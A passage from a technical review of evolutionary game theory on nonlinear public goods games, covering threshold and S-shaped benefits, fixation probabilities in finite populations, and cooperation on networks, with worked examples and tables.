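A pool with $k$ contributors is worth $k\,r(k)\,c$. A player with $j$ cooperating co-players who switches to contributing raises it from $j\,r(j)\,c$ to $(j+1)\,r(j+1)\,c$. Substituting the formula for $r(k)$, taking one $N$-th of the increase and subtracting the cost gives the gain from switching:

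$$d_j = c\left[\frac{1}{N}\left(r_1 + \frac{2j}{N-1}(r_N-r_1)\right) - 1\right].$$

Successive contributions here differ by a constant amount, whereas in the $w$ model they differ by a constant ratio. Since $d_j$ depends linearly on $j$, averaging it only requires the mean number of cooperating co-players, $(N-1)x$. Therefore

$$g(x) = c\left[\frac{r_1 + 2x(r_N - r_1)}{N} - 1\right], \qquad x^* = \frac{N-r_1}{2(r_N-r_1)}.$$

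(The replicator equation printed in the preprint has $r_1 - r_N$ in place of $r_N - r_1$. That version contradicts the paper's own formula for $x^*$, which agrees with the one derived here.)

Cooperators can invade when rare if $r_1 > N$, and full cooperation is stable if $2r_N - r_1 > N$. Hauert and McAvoy describe the nonlinearity with a single parameter $a$ by setting $r_1 = r - a$ and $r_N = r + a$, so returns rise when $a$ is positive and fall when it is negative. With $N = 8$ and $r = 5$, cooperators can invade if $a < -3$, full cooperation is stable if $a > 1$, and the equilibrium fraction of cooperators is $x^* = (3+a)/(4a)$.

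| Nonlinearity | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $a < -3$ | Coexistence | a = −4, x* = 0.06 |
| $-3 < a < 1$ | Defection takes over | a = 0 (linear game) |
| $a > 1$ | Bistability | a = 2, x* = 0.63; a = 4, x* = 0.44 |

At $a = -4$, a pool with four contributors is worth $22.3c$, but a pool with eight is worth only $8c$, because each contributor from the fifth onwards makes the pool smaller. Later contributors shrink the pool throughout the coexistence regime for these values of $N$ and $r$, so the example describes overcrowding more than ordinary diminishing returns. The model can also produce coexistence without overcrowding. With $r_1 = 10$ and $r_N = 6$ in groups of eight, every contributor enlarges the pool, and a quarter of the population cooperates at equilibrium.

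Group size also has a different effect than in the $w$ model. For fixed $r$ and positive $a$, the barrier to cooperation rises steadily with $N$, and defection takes over once $N$ exceeds $r + 3a$. Very large groups never make cooperation easier, because the multiplication factor can't exceed $r + a$ no matter how many people contribute.

Hauert and McAvoy also consider players who occasionally switch strategy at random, so a population always contains a few of each type. With a mutation rate of 1%, falling or slightly rising returns lead to a single mixed equilibrium. Only stronger synergy restores two stable states, one with few cooperators and one with many.

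### Threshold games

In a threshold game, a group gets the good only if at least $m$ members contribute. Let $B$ be the benefit that each member of a successful group receives. Further contributors add nothing, and contributors in unsuccessful groups lose their cost $c$. Contributing changes the result only for a player with exactly $m-1$ cooperating co-players. That player gains $B - c$ by switching, and everyone else loses $c$. The average gain is therefore

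$$g(x) = B\binom{N-1}{m-1}x^{m-1}(1-x)^{N-m} - c,$$

in which $B$ is multiplied by the probability of being the pivotal contributor.

If one contributor is enough ($m = 1$), the game is the volunteer's dilemma. (Some authors, including Archetti and Scheuring, use this name for any threshold.) The gains start positive and then turn negative, so there is one stable mixture, at

$$x^* = 1 - (c/B)^{1/(N-1)}.$$

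This is the limit of the discounting game as $w$ approaches zero. If $c$ is a tenth of $B$, 90% of players volunteer in pairs, 44% in groups of five and 11% in groups of 20. The chance that nobody in a group volunteers rises from 1% to 6% and then 9%. Adding potential volunteers therefore makes the group slightly less likely to get the good.

If the benefit requires everyone to contribute ($m = N$), a player can gain by contributing only when all the others do. This is a stag hunt, with an unstable equilibrium at $x^* = (c/B)^{1/(N-1)}$.

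For intermediate thresholds, the net gain from contributing goes from negative to positive and back to negative as the share of cooperators rises. When cooperators are rare, few groups are exactly one contributor short, and most contributions are wasted on groups that fail. When cooperators are very common, most groups already have enough contributors. A player is pivotal often enough to recover the cost of contributing only at intermediate shares. There is an unstable equilibrium where the gain turns positive and a stable one where it turns negative again.

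The probability of being pivotal is highest at $x = (m-1)/(N-1)$. If $c/B$ exceeds this maximum probability, both equilibria disappear and defection takes over. The table gives results for groups of five, with equilibria calculated for $c/B = 0.1$.

| Contributors needed | Highest c/B that allows cooperation | Unstable share of cooperators | Stable share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 0.44 |
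| 2 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.56 | 1 |

A higher threshold thus produces more cooperators at the stable equilibrium, but it also raises the share of cooperators needed to reach it. Boza and Számadó (2010), in *Beneficial laggards*, found the same pattern when they simulated individual players in groups of five, and the results closely matched the equations.

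In the game that needs three cooperators among five players, the stable share of cooperators falls gradually as the cost rises, reaching one half when $c/B = 0.375$. At any higher cost, it drops abruptly to zero. Lowering the cost again doesn't restore cooperation, because full defection remains stable.

The larger the group, the lower the cost must be for cooperation to persist. When half the co-players must contribute for a player to be pivotal, the highest $c/B$ that allows cooperation is 0.375 in groups of five, 0.18 in groups of 21 and 0.08 in groups of 101. Archetti and Scheuring note that in very large groups both equilibria lie close to $(m-1)/(N-1)$. But if $c/B$ is fixed, the two equilibria eventually meet and disappear as the group grows, which happens at about 65 members for $c/B = 0.1$.

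### Variations on the threshold

In one of the many cost-sharing schemes that theorists have proposed, contributors to a successful group split the cost, so each pays less when there are more of them. An earlier proof showed that this game has either two mixed equilibria or none, except at one critical cost. Peña and colleagues call the proof's argument "ingenious but rather involved" and show that the same result holds for intermediate thresholds whatever the costs are, as long as every contributor pays something. The gains have the same pattern of signs in all these games.

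Refunding contributions when a group misses its threshold makes full defection unstable. A player then loses nothing by contributing to a group that still falls short, and gains by making the contribution that reaches the threshold. With three of five contributors needed and $c/B = 0.1$, a refund leaves the stable share of cooperators at 85% and removes the 15% share that cooperators would otherwise have to exceed to spread. The first cooperators would still spread very slowly, because they rarely meet the two others they need.

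A threshold can also arise when the return is linear, if the game is repeated. Suppose some players contribute in the first round and then continue only if at least $m$ group members contributed in the previous round. A player whose first contribution brings the number up to $m$ secures cooperation in all later rounds. Peña and colleagues show that choosing between this strategy and constant defection is equivalent to a threshold game. For intermediate values of $m$, the game has two mixed equilibria if the expected number of rounds is large enough.

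### S-shaped benefits

A strict threshold is the extreme case of an S-shaped benefit, which rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. Archetti and Scheuring model the benefit to each member of a group with $k$ cooperators as

$$B\,\frac{\ell(k)-\ell(0)}{\ell(N)-\ell(0)}, \qquad \ell(k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s(k-h)}}.$$

The curve is steepest at its inflection point, $h$ cooperators, and $s$ sets how steep it is there. The game becomes linear as $s$ approaches zero and approaches a strict threshold game as $s$ grows.

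Each contributor's addition to the benefit first rises and then falls with the number of other contributors, so the average gain has a single peak. A strict threshold above one always makes the first gain negative, but a smooth curve needn't do so. The signs of the first gain, the last gain and the peak together determine the outcome:

| First gain | Last gain | Peak of the average gain | Outcome |
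|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | Negative | Defection takes over |
| Negative | Negative | Positive | Full defection and a mixture are both stable |
| Positive | Negative | Positive | Coexistence from any mixed starting point |
| Negative | Positive | Positive | Full defection and full cooperation are both stable |
| Positive | Positive | Positive | Cooperation takes over |

Raising the cost lowers all the gains by the same amount without moving the peak. Changing the steepness has a more complicated effect, because a steeper curve concentrates the rise in benefit over fewer additional contributors. In the next table, groups have five members and the curve is steepest halfway between the second and third contributor.

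| Steepness s | Cooperation takes over if c/B is below | Defection takes over if c/B is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Infinite (threshold of three) | never | 0.375 |

At costs between the two limits, full defection and a mixture of cooperators and defectors are both stable. A steeper curve therefore allows some cooperation at higher costs, but also creates a barrier to cooperation at low costs, where a gentler curve has none.

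Archetti and Scheuring argue that the volunteer's dilemma, which they define broadly, is a good approximation to most nonlinear public goods because the steepness of the benefit curve shifts the mixed equilibria only slightly. This is correct at $c/B = 0.2$, where the equilibria are at 0.21 and 0.79 for $s = 1$ and at 0.24 and 0.76 for a strict threshold. The approximation fails at $c/B = 0.1$, where cooperation takes over from any starting point if $s = 1$ but dies out under a strict threshold unless more than 15% of the population cooperates. Boza and Számadó also found that steepness hardly affects the highest sustainable cost once the curve is fairly steep, except where the whole group must contribute.

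Moving the inflection point to a smaller number of cooperators can remove the barrier to cooperation but reduce the share of cooperators at equilibrium. With $s = 3$ and $c/B = 0.1$, a curve that is steepest at 2.5 cooperators has a barrier at 11% cooperators and a stable mixture at 89%. If the curve is steepest at 1.5 instead, the first contribution repays its cost and the barrier disappears, but only 70% cooperate at equilibrium.

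The same analysis applies to other benefit curves. If the benefit is zero below the threshold and then grows linearly, each contributor above the threshold adds $b/N$ to everyone's payoff. When $b/N$ exceeds $c$, defectors can't persist among cooperators, and full cooperation replaces the stable mixture. If the benefit rises steeply, levels off and then rises steeply again, the order of the two mixed equilibria reverses. The lower one is then stable, and the population reaches full cooperation only if it starts above the upper one.

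### Players who choose how much to contribute

In the models so far, each player contributes either a fixed amount or nothing. In *Mixed strategy under generalized public goods games* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2015), players instead inherit a probability of contributing. In a very large population, selection raises this probability when the average gain from switching to contributing is positive, so the equilibria are the same as before. But at a stable equilibrium of 0.85, every player contributes 85% of the time, whereas in the earlier models 85% of players always contribute.

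In some models where players choose how much to invest, selection brings the population to an intermediate level and then splits it into high and low contributors. Zhang and colleagues prove that this evolutionary branching can't happen when players choose a probability of contributing. Branching requires a level that attracts the population but that mutants can invade. In their model, both properties depend on whether the gain from contributing rises or falls as others contribute more, so nearby mutants can't invade a probability that attracts the population.

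Deng and Chu (2011), in *Adaptive Evolution of Cooperation through Darwinian Dynamics in Public Goods Games*, let players contribute any share of an endowment. They require an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) to resist invasion, meaning that no rare alternative does better once everyone has adopted it. It must also be convergence-stable, meaning that selection moves a population with slightly different contributions towards it. The original definition by Maynard Smith and Price requires only resistance to invasion, so a strategy could qualify even if selection would never lead a population to it.

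Suppose one player contributes a share $v$ of its endowment and each co-player contributes $u$. The player's payoff, apart from its initial endowment, is

$$r\,P\!\left(\frac{v+(N-1)u}{N}\right) - v,$$

where $P$ describes the shape of the return. A small increase in $v$ above $u$ pays if $(r/N)P'(u) > 1$. In the linear game $P'(u) = 1$, so contributing nothing is the only ESS when $r$ is below $N$. With an S-shaped return, the condition can hold in the steep middle part of the curve and fail on either side.

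The curve $P(u) = 3u^2 - 2u^3$ illustrates this. It rises from 0 to 1 and is steepest at one half. In groups of four with $r = 3$, the condition becomes $4.5u(1-u) > 1$, which holds when $u$ is between one third and two thirds. Contributions that start below one third of the endowment shrink to nothing, and those that start above it converge on two thirds. At that level each player earns 1.56, compared with 2 if everyone contributed everything. Deng and Chu's own S-shaped curve similarly has an ESS at which players contribute more than half their endowment, if the return is high enough.

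Deng and Chu also approximate a threshold with a series of increasingly steep curves. As the curves steepen, the stable and unstable contributions converge on the threshold. Everyone then contributes just enough to reach it, and in their simulation a small share of non-contributors can destroy cooperation. They conclude that the S-shaped game is a better model of cooperation than the threshold game because its ESS is robust.

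Part of this fragility seems to come from how they calculate payoffs. They use the expected contribution of a player's co-players, so a few defectors push every group below the threshold at once. If groups instead form at random, many still contain only contributors. In the earlier table, the five-member game that needs everyone's contribution can withstand up to 44% defectors when $c/B = 0.1$.

The position of the threshold also matters in structured populations. In *Evolutionary dynamics of continuous public goods games in structured populations* (2025), an S-shaped benefit with a low threshold leads to a single ESS, while an intermediate threshold can add an unstable level that contributions must first exceed.

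### Whether cooperation needs relatedness, repetition or punishment

In the linear game with $r$ below $N$, cooperation survives only with an additional mechanism, such as assortment or enforcement. Assortment is a tendency for cooperators to interact with each other, which can result from kinship, spatial structure or repeated encounters. Enforcement works through reward and punishment. Archetti and Scheuring argue that biologists have overestimated the need for both, because public goods in nature are usually nonlinear. Archetti, Scheuring and Yu (2020) go further in *The Non-Tragedy of the Non-Linear Commons*, calling for research on cooperation to move beyond assortment and enforcement.

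In threshold and S-shaped games, a mixture of cooperators and defectors can be stable even among strangers who meet at random and play only once. So biologists who find both living side by side can't conclude from this alone that relatedness or punishment must be at work.

Archetti and colleagues acknowledge that the stable mixture is inefficient, that cooperation fails if cooperators are too rare at the start, and that a high cost rules out cooperation altogether. They cite the sterile workers of social insects as a case where the cost is so extreme that kin selection is necessary.

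The inefficiency is often small. In the volunteer's dilemma with five players and $c/B = 0.1$, the population earns $0.90B$ per player at equilibrium, compared with at most $0.93B$ at any share of cooperators. When a group needs three cooperators out of five, the population earns $0.89B$ out of a possible $0.90B$. The loss grows at higher costs. With $c/B = 0.35$, close to the limit for the three-of-five game, the population earns $0.46B$ out of a possible $0.68B$, and a third of the groups fail to produce the good. The best share of cooperators in these examples is below one because contributions beyond the number needed are wasted.

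A more serious problem is how cooperation starts. In a threshold game that needs two or more contributors and offers no refund, a lone contributor always loses $c$, so rare cooperators can't spread. The nonlinear return can then explain why cooperation persists but not how it began. The claim that assortment is unnecessary holds in full only for goods whose first contribution repays its cost, such as the volunteer's dilemma or an S-shaped benefit with an early inflection point. For other goods, something besides the nonlinear return must first make cooperators common enough to spread.

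Kristensen, Ohtsuki and Chisholm (2022), in *Ancestral social environments plus nonlinear benefits can explain cooperation in human societies*, propose that kinship allowed cooperation to get started in human evolution. In their model, players hunt in groups that need a minimum number of cooperators, and existing members tend to recruit their relatives. When this tendency is strong, a rare cooperator often has other cooperators in its group, because relatives share its strategy, and so cooperation can spread. If people later hunt more often with strangers, cooperation may survive even though it could not have started under those conditions.

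Cooperation can survive among strangers in only one of their two examples. Both have groups of eight, and each member receives a benefit of 3 if the hunt succeeds. In the first, a hunt needs five cooperators, who each lose 1 whether or not it succeeds. The cost-to-benefit ratio is 0.33, but cooperation can persist in random groups only up to a ratio of 0.29, so it disappears if people stop favouring relatives. In the second, a hunt needs only four cooperators, and they lose just 0.5 if it fails. Their payoffs imply that cooperation among strangers then survives if more than about 30% of people cooperate at the start, and settles at 47%. Kristensen and colleagues find that once a population has lost cooperation, the tendency to group with kin must rise well above the level at which cooperation collapsed to restore it.

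Competition between groups can also help cooperation overcome the barrier. Boza and Számadó added contests for territory to their threshold game, requiring all five members of each group to take part in the defence. Populations could then escape full defection, even when well mixed. The contests favoured groups with close to the threshold number of cooperators, not those with the most. When defence was voluntary and costly, the barrier returned in the well-mixed population but not in the spatial one. This route also involves assortment, since Archetti and Scheuring themselves count selection between groups as a form of it.

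## Finite populations: when chance decides

Cooperators that start below an unstable equilibrium always die out in an infinite population, but in a finite one they sometimes take over, because chance can raise their numbers to the point where selection favors them. Chance can also eliminate a type that selection would otherwise maintain. The useful quantities are therefore each type's probability of taking over and the share of time the population spends with each.

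### From imitation to fixation

Consider a population of $Z$ players, $i$ of whom cooperate. In the pairwise comparison model, each update picks one player at random and a second player as a possible role model. The first player copies the second with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(P_{\text{model}}-P_{\text{player}})}},$$

where each $P$ is an average payoff and $\beta$ is the strength of selection. At $\beta = 0$ the player tosses a fair coin. When $\beta$ is very large, the player almost always copies someone who earns more and almost never copies someone who earns less. Weak selection means that $\beta$ is close to zero, which is reasonable if the game is only one of many influences on success.

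Let $\Delta_i$ be the average payoff of cooperators minus that of defectors. The number of cooperators changes by at most one per update, and a decrease is $e^{-\beta\Delta_i}$ times as likely as an increase. Without mutation, one type eventually takes over. The probability that a single cooperator's strategy does so in a population of defectors is its fixation probability,

$$\rho_C = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{m=1}^{Z-1}\exp\left(-\beta\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Delta_i\right)}.$$

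If payoffs have no effect, this is $1/Z$, because every player's strategy is equally likely to be the one that spreads. The fixation probability of a single defector among cooperators, $\rho_D$, follows from the ratio

$$\frac{\rho_C}{\rho_D} = \exp\left(\beta\sum_{i=1}^{Z-1}\Delta_i\right).$$

Suppose that players occasionally switch strategy at random, but so rarely that each mutant's strategy disappears or takes over before the next mutant arises. The population then alternates between full cooperation and full defection, spending a fraction $\rho_C/(\rho_C+\rho_D)$ of its time in full cooperation. Hauert and McAvoy note that a successful neutral mutant needs about $Z^2$ updates to take over, so under weak selection the mutation rate per update must be well below $1/Z^2$.

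### Two tests of success

Two criteria are commonly used to judge whether selection helps cooperation. The first is whether a single cooperator mutant is more likely to take over the population than a neutral mutant, which is true if $\rho_C > 1/Z$. The second is whether cooperators are more abundant than defectors in the long run, which is true if $\rho_C > \rho_D$. A strategy can meet either criterion without meeting the other.

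Under weak selection, the fixation probability is approximately

$$\rho_C \approx \frac{1}{Z} + \frac{\beta}{Z^2}\sum_{i=1}^{Z-1}(Z-i)\,\Delta_i .$$

The payoff difference matters most when cooperators are rare, because a mutant's lineage has to survive that stage first. But long-run abundance depends on the sum of the $\Delta_i$, which gives every stage equal weight.

In a large population where the payoff difference is a straight line, the first weighting gives the line's value at $x = 1/3$ and the second gives its value at $x = 1/2$. This explains the one-third rule for two-player games. If both pure states are stable, a cooperator mutant is more likely than a neutral one to take over the population when the unstable equilibrium $x^*$ is below 1/3. Cooperators are more abundant than defectors when $x^*$ is below 1/2, where cooperation has the larger basin of attraction and is called risk-dominant.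 According to *Universality of weak selection* (2010), the one-third rule was first found in the Moran process, in which individuals reproduce in proportion to fitness and their offspring replace others at random, and later in several related processes.

Hauert and McAvoy extend both rules to groups whose multiplication factor changes in a straight line from $r_1$ with one contributor to $r_N$ with $N$. Under weak selection, a cooperator mutant beats a neutral one if

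$$2r_N + r_1 > \frac{3N(Z-1)}{Z-N},$$

and cooperators are more abundant if

$$r_N > \frac{N(Z-1)}{Z-N}.$$

(The preprint prints the first condition with an extra factor of $N$, which does not follow from its formula for $\rho_C$.) In large populations, the two conditions reduce to $2r_N + r_1 > 3N$ and $r_N > N$. The table shows the corresponding positions of the mixed equilibrium.

| Mixed equilibrium x* | Rising returns (bistability) | Falling returns (coexistence) |
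|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Only cooperator mutants beat neutral ones; cooperators more abundant | Only defector mutants beat neutral ones; defectors more abundant |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | Neither beats neutral; cooperators more abundant | Both beat neutral; defectors more abundant |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | Neither beats neutral; defectors more abundant | Both beat neutral; cooperators more abundant |
| Above 2/3 | Only defector mutants beat neutral ones; defectors more abundant | Only cooperator mutants beat neutral ones; cooperators more abundant |

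(The preprint's text assigns "both" to rising returns and "neither" to falling ones, but its inequalities imply the reverse.)

These positions carry over to groups only because the average gain in this model is a straight line. For any group game, Gokhale and Traulsen (2010), in *Evolutionary games in the multiverse*, give conditions that depend directly on the payoffs. In terms of the gains from switching, the large-population versions, which Kurokawa and Ihara had found in 2009, are

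$$\sum_{j=0}^{N-1}(N-j)\,d_j > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{j=0}^{N-1}d_j > 0$$

for beating a neutral mutant and for greater abundance, respectively. Neither refers to $x^*$. Suppose, for example, that all five members of a group must contribute for each to receive $B$. A cooperator mutant beats a neutral one if $B > 15c$, and cooperators are more abundant if $B > 5c$. The corresponding limits on the unstable equilibrium are 0.51 and 0.67, well above one third and one half.

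### Why only the all-cooperator return matters

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*, let the multiplication factor $r(k)$ be any function of the number of contributors. They prove that, under weak selection and rare mutation, cooperators are more abundant exactly when

$$r(N) > \frac{N(Z-1)}{Z-N}.$$

The returns in groups with fewer than $N$ contributors make no difference.

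The reason is easiest to see in a large population, where the sum of the gains from switching decides the outcome. With $k$ contributors, each member's share is $s_k = k\,r(k)\,c/N$, so $d_j = s_{j+1} - s_j - c$. Adding the gains gives

$$(s_1-s_0)+(s_2-s_1)+\dots+(s_N-s_{N-1}) - Nc = s_N - s_0 - Nc.$$

Every intermediate share appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Since $s_0 = 0$ and $s_N = r(N)c$, the sum is positive when $r(N) > N$.

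In a finite population, the cancellation also has to account for the fact that players can't be their own co-players. Add up the average payoffs over every population from one cooperator to $Z-1$. For each group composition with 1 to $N-1$ cooperators, the cooperators' payoff and the defectors' payoff both receive weight $Z/N$. They differ only by $c$, so the shared benefit cancels and a cost of $Zc/N$ remains. Groups of $N$ cooperators have weight $(Z-N)/N$ and contain no defectors to offset their payoff of $r(N)c - c$. Groups of defectors earn nothing. Therefore

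$$\sum_{i=1}^{Z-1}\Delta_i = \frac{Z-N}{N}\bigl(r(N)c-c\bigr) - (N-1)\frac{Zc}{N} = c\left[r(N)\frac{Z-N}{N}-(Z-1)\right],$$

which is positive exactly when $r(N)$ exceeds the threshold.

Wang and colleagues tested the result in simulations with 100 players and groups of five. Linear, exponential and step-function returns gave nearly the same share of cooperators when they had the same value of $r(N)$.

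They leave stronger selection for future work, but they don't need to assume weak selection to determine which type is more abundant. The ratio $\rho_C/\rho_D$ exceeds 1 whenever the sum of the $\Delta_i$ is positive, whatever the value of $\beta$. Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008), in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, use this relation for two-player games with the same imitation rule. The assumption of rare mutation matters much more.

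### A synergistic game with 100 players

The earlier synergy example, with $N = 5$, $b = 4$, $c = 1$ and $w = 1.2$, shows how different the finite and infinite models can be. Five contributions are worth 29.8 in total, so the all-cooperator return is $29.8/5 \approx 5.95$. This exceeds the threshold for $Z = 100$, which is $5 \times 99/95 \approx 5.21$, so cooperators are more abundant in the long run. Yet in an infinite population they die out if they start below 29%. Selection also opposes rare cooperators in the finite population, where defectors earn more on average as long as there are at most 34 cooperators.

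The table gives exact fixation probabilities for different strengths of selection. The last column assumes that mutation is so rare that the population is almost always in a pure state.

| Selection strength β | Chance that one cooperator takes over | Chance that one defector takes over | Time in full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 99.8 | 1 in 115 | 53.5% |
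| 0.1 | 1 in 108 | 1 in 441 | 80% |
| 1 | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 2.4 billion | Over 99.999% |

Cooperators are more abundant than defectors at every positive $\beta$ because defector mutants are even less likely to take over than cooperator mutants. However, a cooperator mutant has only a tiny advantage over a neutral one, and this advantage disappears when $\beta$ is a little above 0.02. At $\beta = 1$, about one in 1,800 cooperator mutants takes over.

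Cooperators are more abundant than defectors when the population size $Z$ is at least 26, but under weak selection a cooperator mutant is more likely to take over than a neutral one only when $Z$ is at least 89. If selection isn't weak, a larger population also makes the barrier harder to cross. With 1,000 players and $\beta = 1$, the chance that one cooperator takes over is below 1 in $10^{15}$. Cooperation is still the more abundant state in the very long run, but a population that starts with defectors might not reach it in any realistic time.

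The discounting example ($b = 6$, $c = 1$, $w = 0.8$) gives the opposite result. Cooperators can invade when rare, but the all-cooperator return is only 4.03, and defectors are more abundant under rare mutation. With weak selection, a cooperator mutant is also less likely to take over than a neutral one, because later losses outweigh its early advantage.

### Simpson's paradox and groups that include everyone

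The cancellation in Wang and colleagues' proof is closely related to Simpson's paradox, in which cooperators earn more than defectors on average despite earning less in every mixed group. Suppose half of a very large population cooperates in the synergy example. In mixed groups, cooperators average 1.83 and defectors 1.98. But one cooperator in 16 is in a group of five cooperators and earns 4.95, while one defector in 16 is in a group of five defectors and earns nothing. Including these players raises the cooperators' average to 2.03 and lowers the defectors' to 1.86.

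This can't happen if the group is the whole population. Every population with both types is then a single mixed group, so $\Delta_i = -c$ for every $i$, and selection always favours defectors. Hauert and McAvoy note that this holds even when contributing would raise a defector's own payoff. Suppose the four players in the earlier example with $r = 6$ are the entire population, and three of them cooperate. By contributing, the defector would raise its payoff from 90 to 100, but the others' payoffs would rise from 70 to 100, so it would no longer earn more than they do. Imitation depends on relative payoffs, so defection spreads. Hauert and McAvoy describe withholding a contribution here as spite, since the defector gives up some of its own payoff and harms the others more.

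The same effect raises the threshold for $r(N)$ as groups approach the size of the population. In a population of 100, cooperators are more abundant if the all-cooperator return exceeds 5.21 in groups of five, 99 in groups of 50 and 891 in groups of 90. When the group is the whole population ($N = Z$), no return is high enough.

### Adding punishment

Wang and colleagues also add punishers, who contribute and pay a further cost to fine each defector in their group. Under weak selection and rare mutation, the long-run shares of the three types depend on the fine, the cost of imposing it, and the returns in all-cooperator and all-punisher groups. If the return depends only on the total number of contributors and the fine exceeds the cost of imposing it, punishers are more abundant than cooperators at any return. With groups of five among 100 players, $c = 1$, a fine of 0.1 and a punishment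 cost of 0.01, punishers make up more than a third of the long-run average when the full-contribution return exceeds 4.26. Cooperators do so only above 5.21, the same threshold as without punishment. The result seems to avoid the usual problem that cooperators benefit from punishment without paying for it, largely because mutation is assumed to be rare. At most two types are then present at once, so punishers competing with cooperators have no defectors to punish and pay nothing extra.

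### Waiting times and lasting mixtures

Long-run abundance does not show how long a takeover lasts. In *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, Antal and Scheuring calculate this time for two-player games in the Moran process. A neutral mutant that takes over a population of size $Z$ needs $Z(Z-1)$ updates on average, or 9,900 when $Z=100$. In large populations, takeovers are faster than this if at least one pure state is stable. In a bistable game, most mutants fail, but the few that succeed do so quickly. If the two types coexist, the takeover time grows exponentially with population size. Antal and Scheuring also prove that a successful cooperator and a successful defector take equally long on average, even if one is far more likely to succeed. This result holds for any process in which the number of cooperators changes by at most one per update, so it also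 applies to group games.

*Evolutionary multiplayer games*, a review by Gokhale and Traulsen (2014), describes games in which a mutant that always earns more than its rival takes longer to take over the population than a neutral mutant would. Larger groups can make this slowdown worse.

Coexistence also makes the condition on mutation far stricter, because a mixture can last so long that new mutants arise well before either type takes over. For coexistence games, *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) gives a limit on the mutation rate of order $Z^{-1/2}e^{-Z}$, or about $10^{-45}$ for $Z = 100$ players.

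Wang and colleagues' rule can be misleading in the volunteer's dilemma, where one contributor per group is enough. In groups of five with $B = 10$ and $c = 1$, the all-cooperator return is 10, so the rule predicts that cooperators are more abundant in a population of 100. But selection maintains a mixture with about 43 cooperators, and at $\beta = 1$ it would take more than $10^{20}$ updates for the population to reach full cooperation by chance. With any realistic mutation rate, the population would stay near the mixture, where defectors are the majority.

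### How mutation and selection change the long-run distribution

Frequent mutation can change which type is more abundant even under weak selection. If mutation keeps the population near an even split, the average gain from switching to cooperation at $x = 1/2$ determines which type is more abundant. This average weights the gains by their binomial probabilities instead of equally, so the intermediate returns no longer cancel. In the volunteer's dilemma above, the average gain at an even split is $10/16 - 1 = -0.375$, so defectors are more abundant.

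*Strategy abundance in evolutionary many-player games with multiple strategies* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2011) derives a weak-selection formula for three-player games in which the relative importance of the payoffs changes with the mutation rate. It also cites a behavioural experiment in which people changed strategies much more often than most models assume. The rare-mutation rule may therefore suit genes better than people who try out different strategies.

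However, Antal and colleagues prove that in two-player games the same condition determines which type is more abundant at every mutation rate and, under the imitation rule used here, at every strength of selection. Their proof requires the payoff difference to be linear in the number of cooperators. Hauert and McAvoy's linear multiplication factor also meets this requirement, so the condition on $r_N$ should be equally robust in that model.

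Hauert and McAvoy calculate the full long-run distribution for this model, using a Moran process with groups of eight, an average return of $r = 5$ and mutation rates of $1/Z$, $1/Z^2$ and $1/Z^3$. They count a population as pure if it contains at most one player of the other type.

| | Frequent mutation (1/Z) | Rare mutation (1/Z³) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak selection | Almost always mixed | Almost always pure, through random drift |
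| Strong selection, coexistence | Mixed | Still mixed, because takeovers take extremely long |
| Strong selection, bistability | Mostly near one of the stable states | Almost always pure, because nearly all invasions fail |

The strength of selection depends on the product $\beta Z$, since chance has less effect in a larger population. As this product grows, the dynamics approach those of the infinite population. In bistable games with strong selection, Hauert and McAvoy found that their numerical results depended on the starting distribution, although in theory the long-run distribution does not. This happens because successful invasions are rare, so a real population could also remain in its starting state for as long as anyone observed it.

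## Cooperation on networks and in overlapping groups

In a well-mixed population, cooperators and defectors draw their co-players from the same pool. Most organisms instead interact with a few neighbours and leave offspring nearby, so cooperators can end up next to other cooperators. Models represent this with a network whose nodes are players and whose links connect neighbours. Whether the network helps cooperation depends on the return from contributions, how the network defines groups, and who competes with whom.

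### Groups made of neighbours

The pairwise links in a network don't define groups of more than two players. The usual solution is to let each player host a game with all its neighbours. If everyone has $N-1$ neighbours, each group has $N$ members and each player takes part in $N$ games, one that it hosts and one hosted by each neighbour. On a square lattice where everyone has four neighbours, a player belongs to five groups of five, and a cooperator pays the cost five times.

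In *Cooperation with both synergistic and local interactions can be worse than each alone*, Li, Wu and Wang (2013) studied the $w$ model on such networks under weak selection and death-birth updating. In each step, a random player dies and the offspring of one of its neighbours takes its place. Each neighbour's chance of reproducing is proportional to its fitness, which depends on its total payoff from all its games.

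An exact analysis would have to track every possible arrangement of cooperators and defectors. Pair approximation tracks only the share of cooperators and the frequency of each type of link, and it ignores loops in the network. Under weak selection, the link frequencies settle long before the share of cooperators changes much. The probability that a neighbour cooperates is then $1/(N-2)$ higher for a cooperator than for a defector. This clustering arises even if payoffs have no effect, because offspring live next to their parents.

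The condition for the linear game follows from comparing a cooperator and a defector that compete for the same vacant site. Apart from that site, each has $N-2$ neighbours, so the cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour than the defector. Its advantage has three parts:

- Both competitors received the same share from the game hosted at the vacant site. In its other $N-1$ games, the cooperator gets back $b/N$ from each of its own contributions.
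- The additional cooperating neighbour contributes to two of the cooperator's games, which adds $2b/N$.
- There is also, on average, one more cooperator two steps away. It shares one game with the cooperator, which adds $b/N$.

The total is $(N+2)b/N$, and the cooperator pays $Nc$. Cooperation is therefore favoured if

$$r > \frac{N^2}{N+2}.$$

For groups of five the threshold is 3.57, compared with 5 in a large well-mixed population. Between these values, selection favours cooperators even though each contributor gets back less from their own contribution than they put in.

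### Discounting and synergy among neighbours

The next table shows the benefit-to-cost ratio above which a cooperator mutant is more likely to take over a very large population than a neutral mutant is. The main values follow from Li and colleagues' equations. Those in brackets are for a well-mixed population with the same group size.

| Neighbours | Discounting (w = 0.95) | Linear | Synergy (w = 1.05) |
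|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.9 (5.3) | 3.6 (5) | 3.3 (4.7) |
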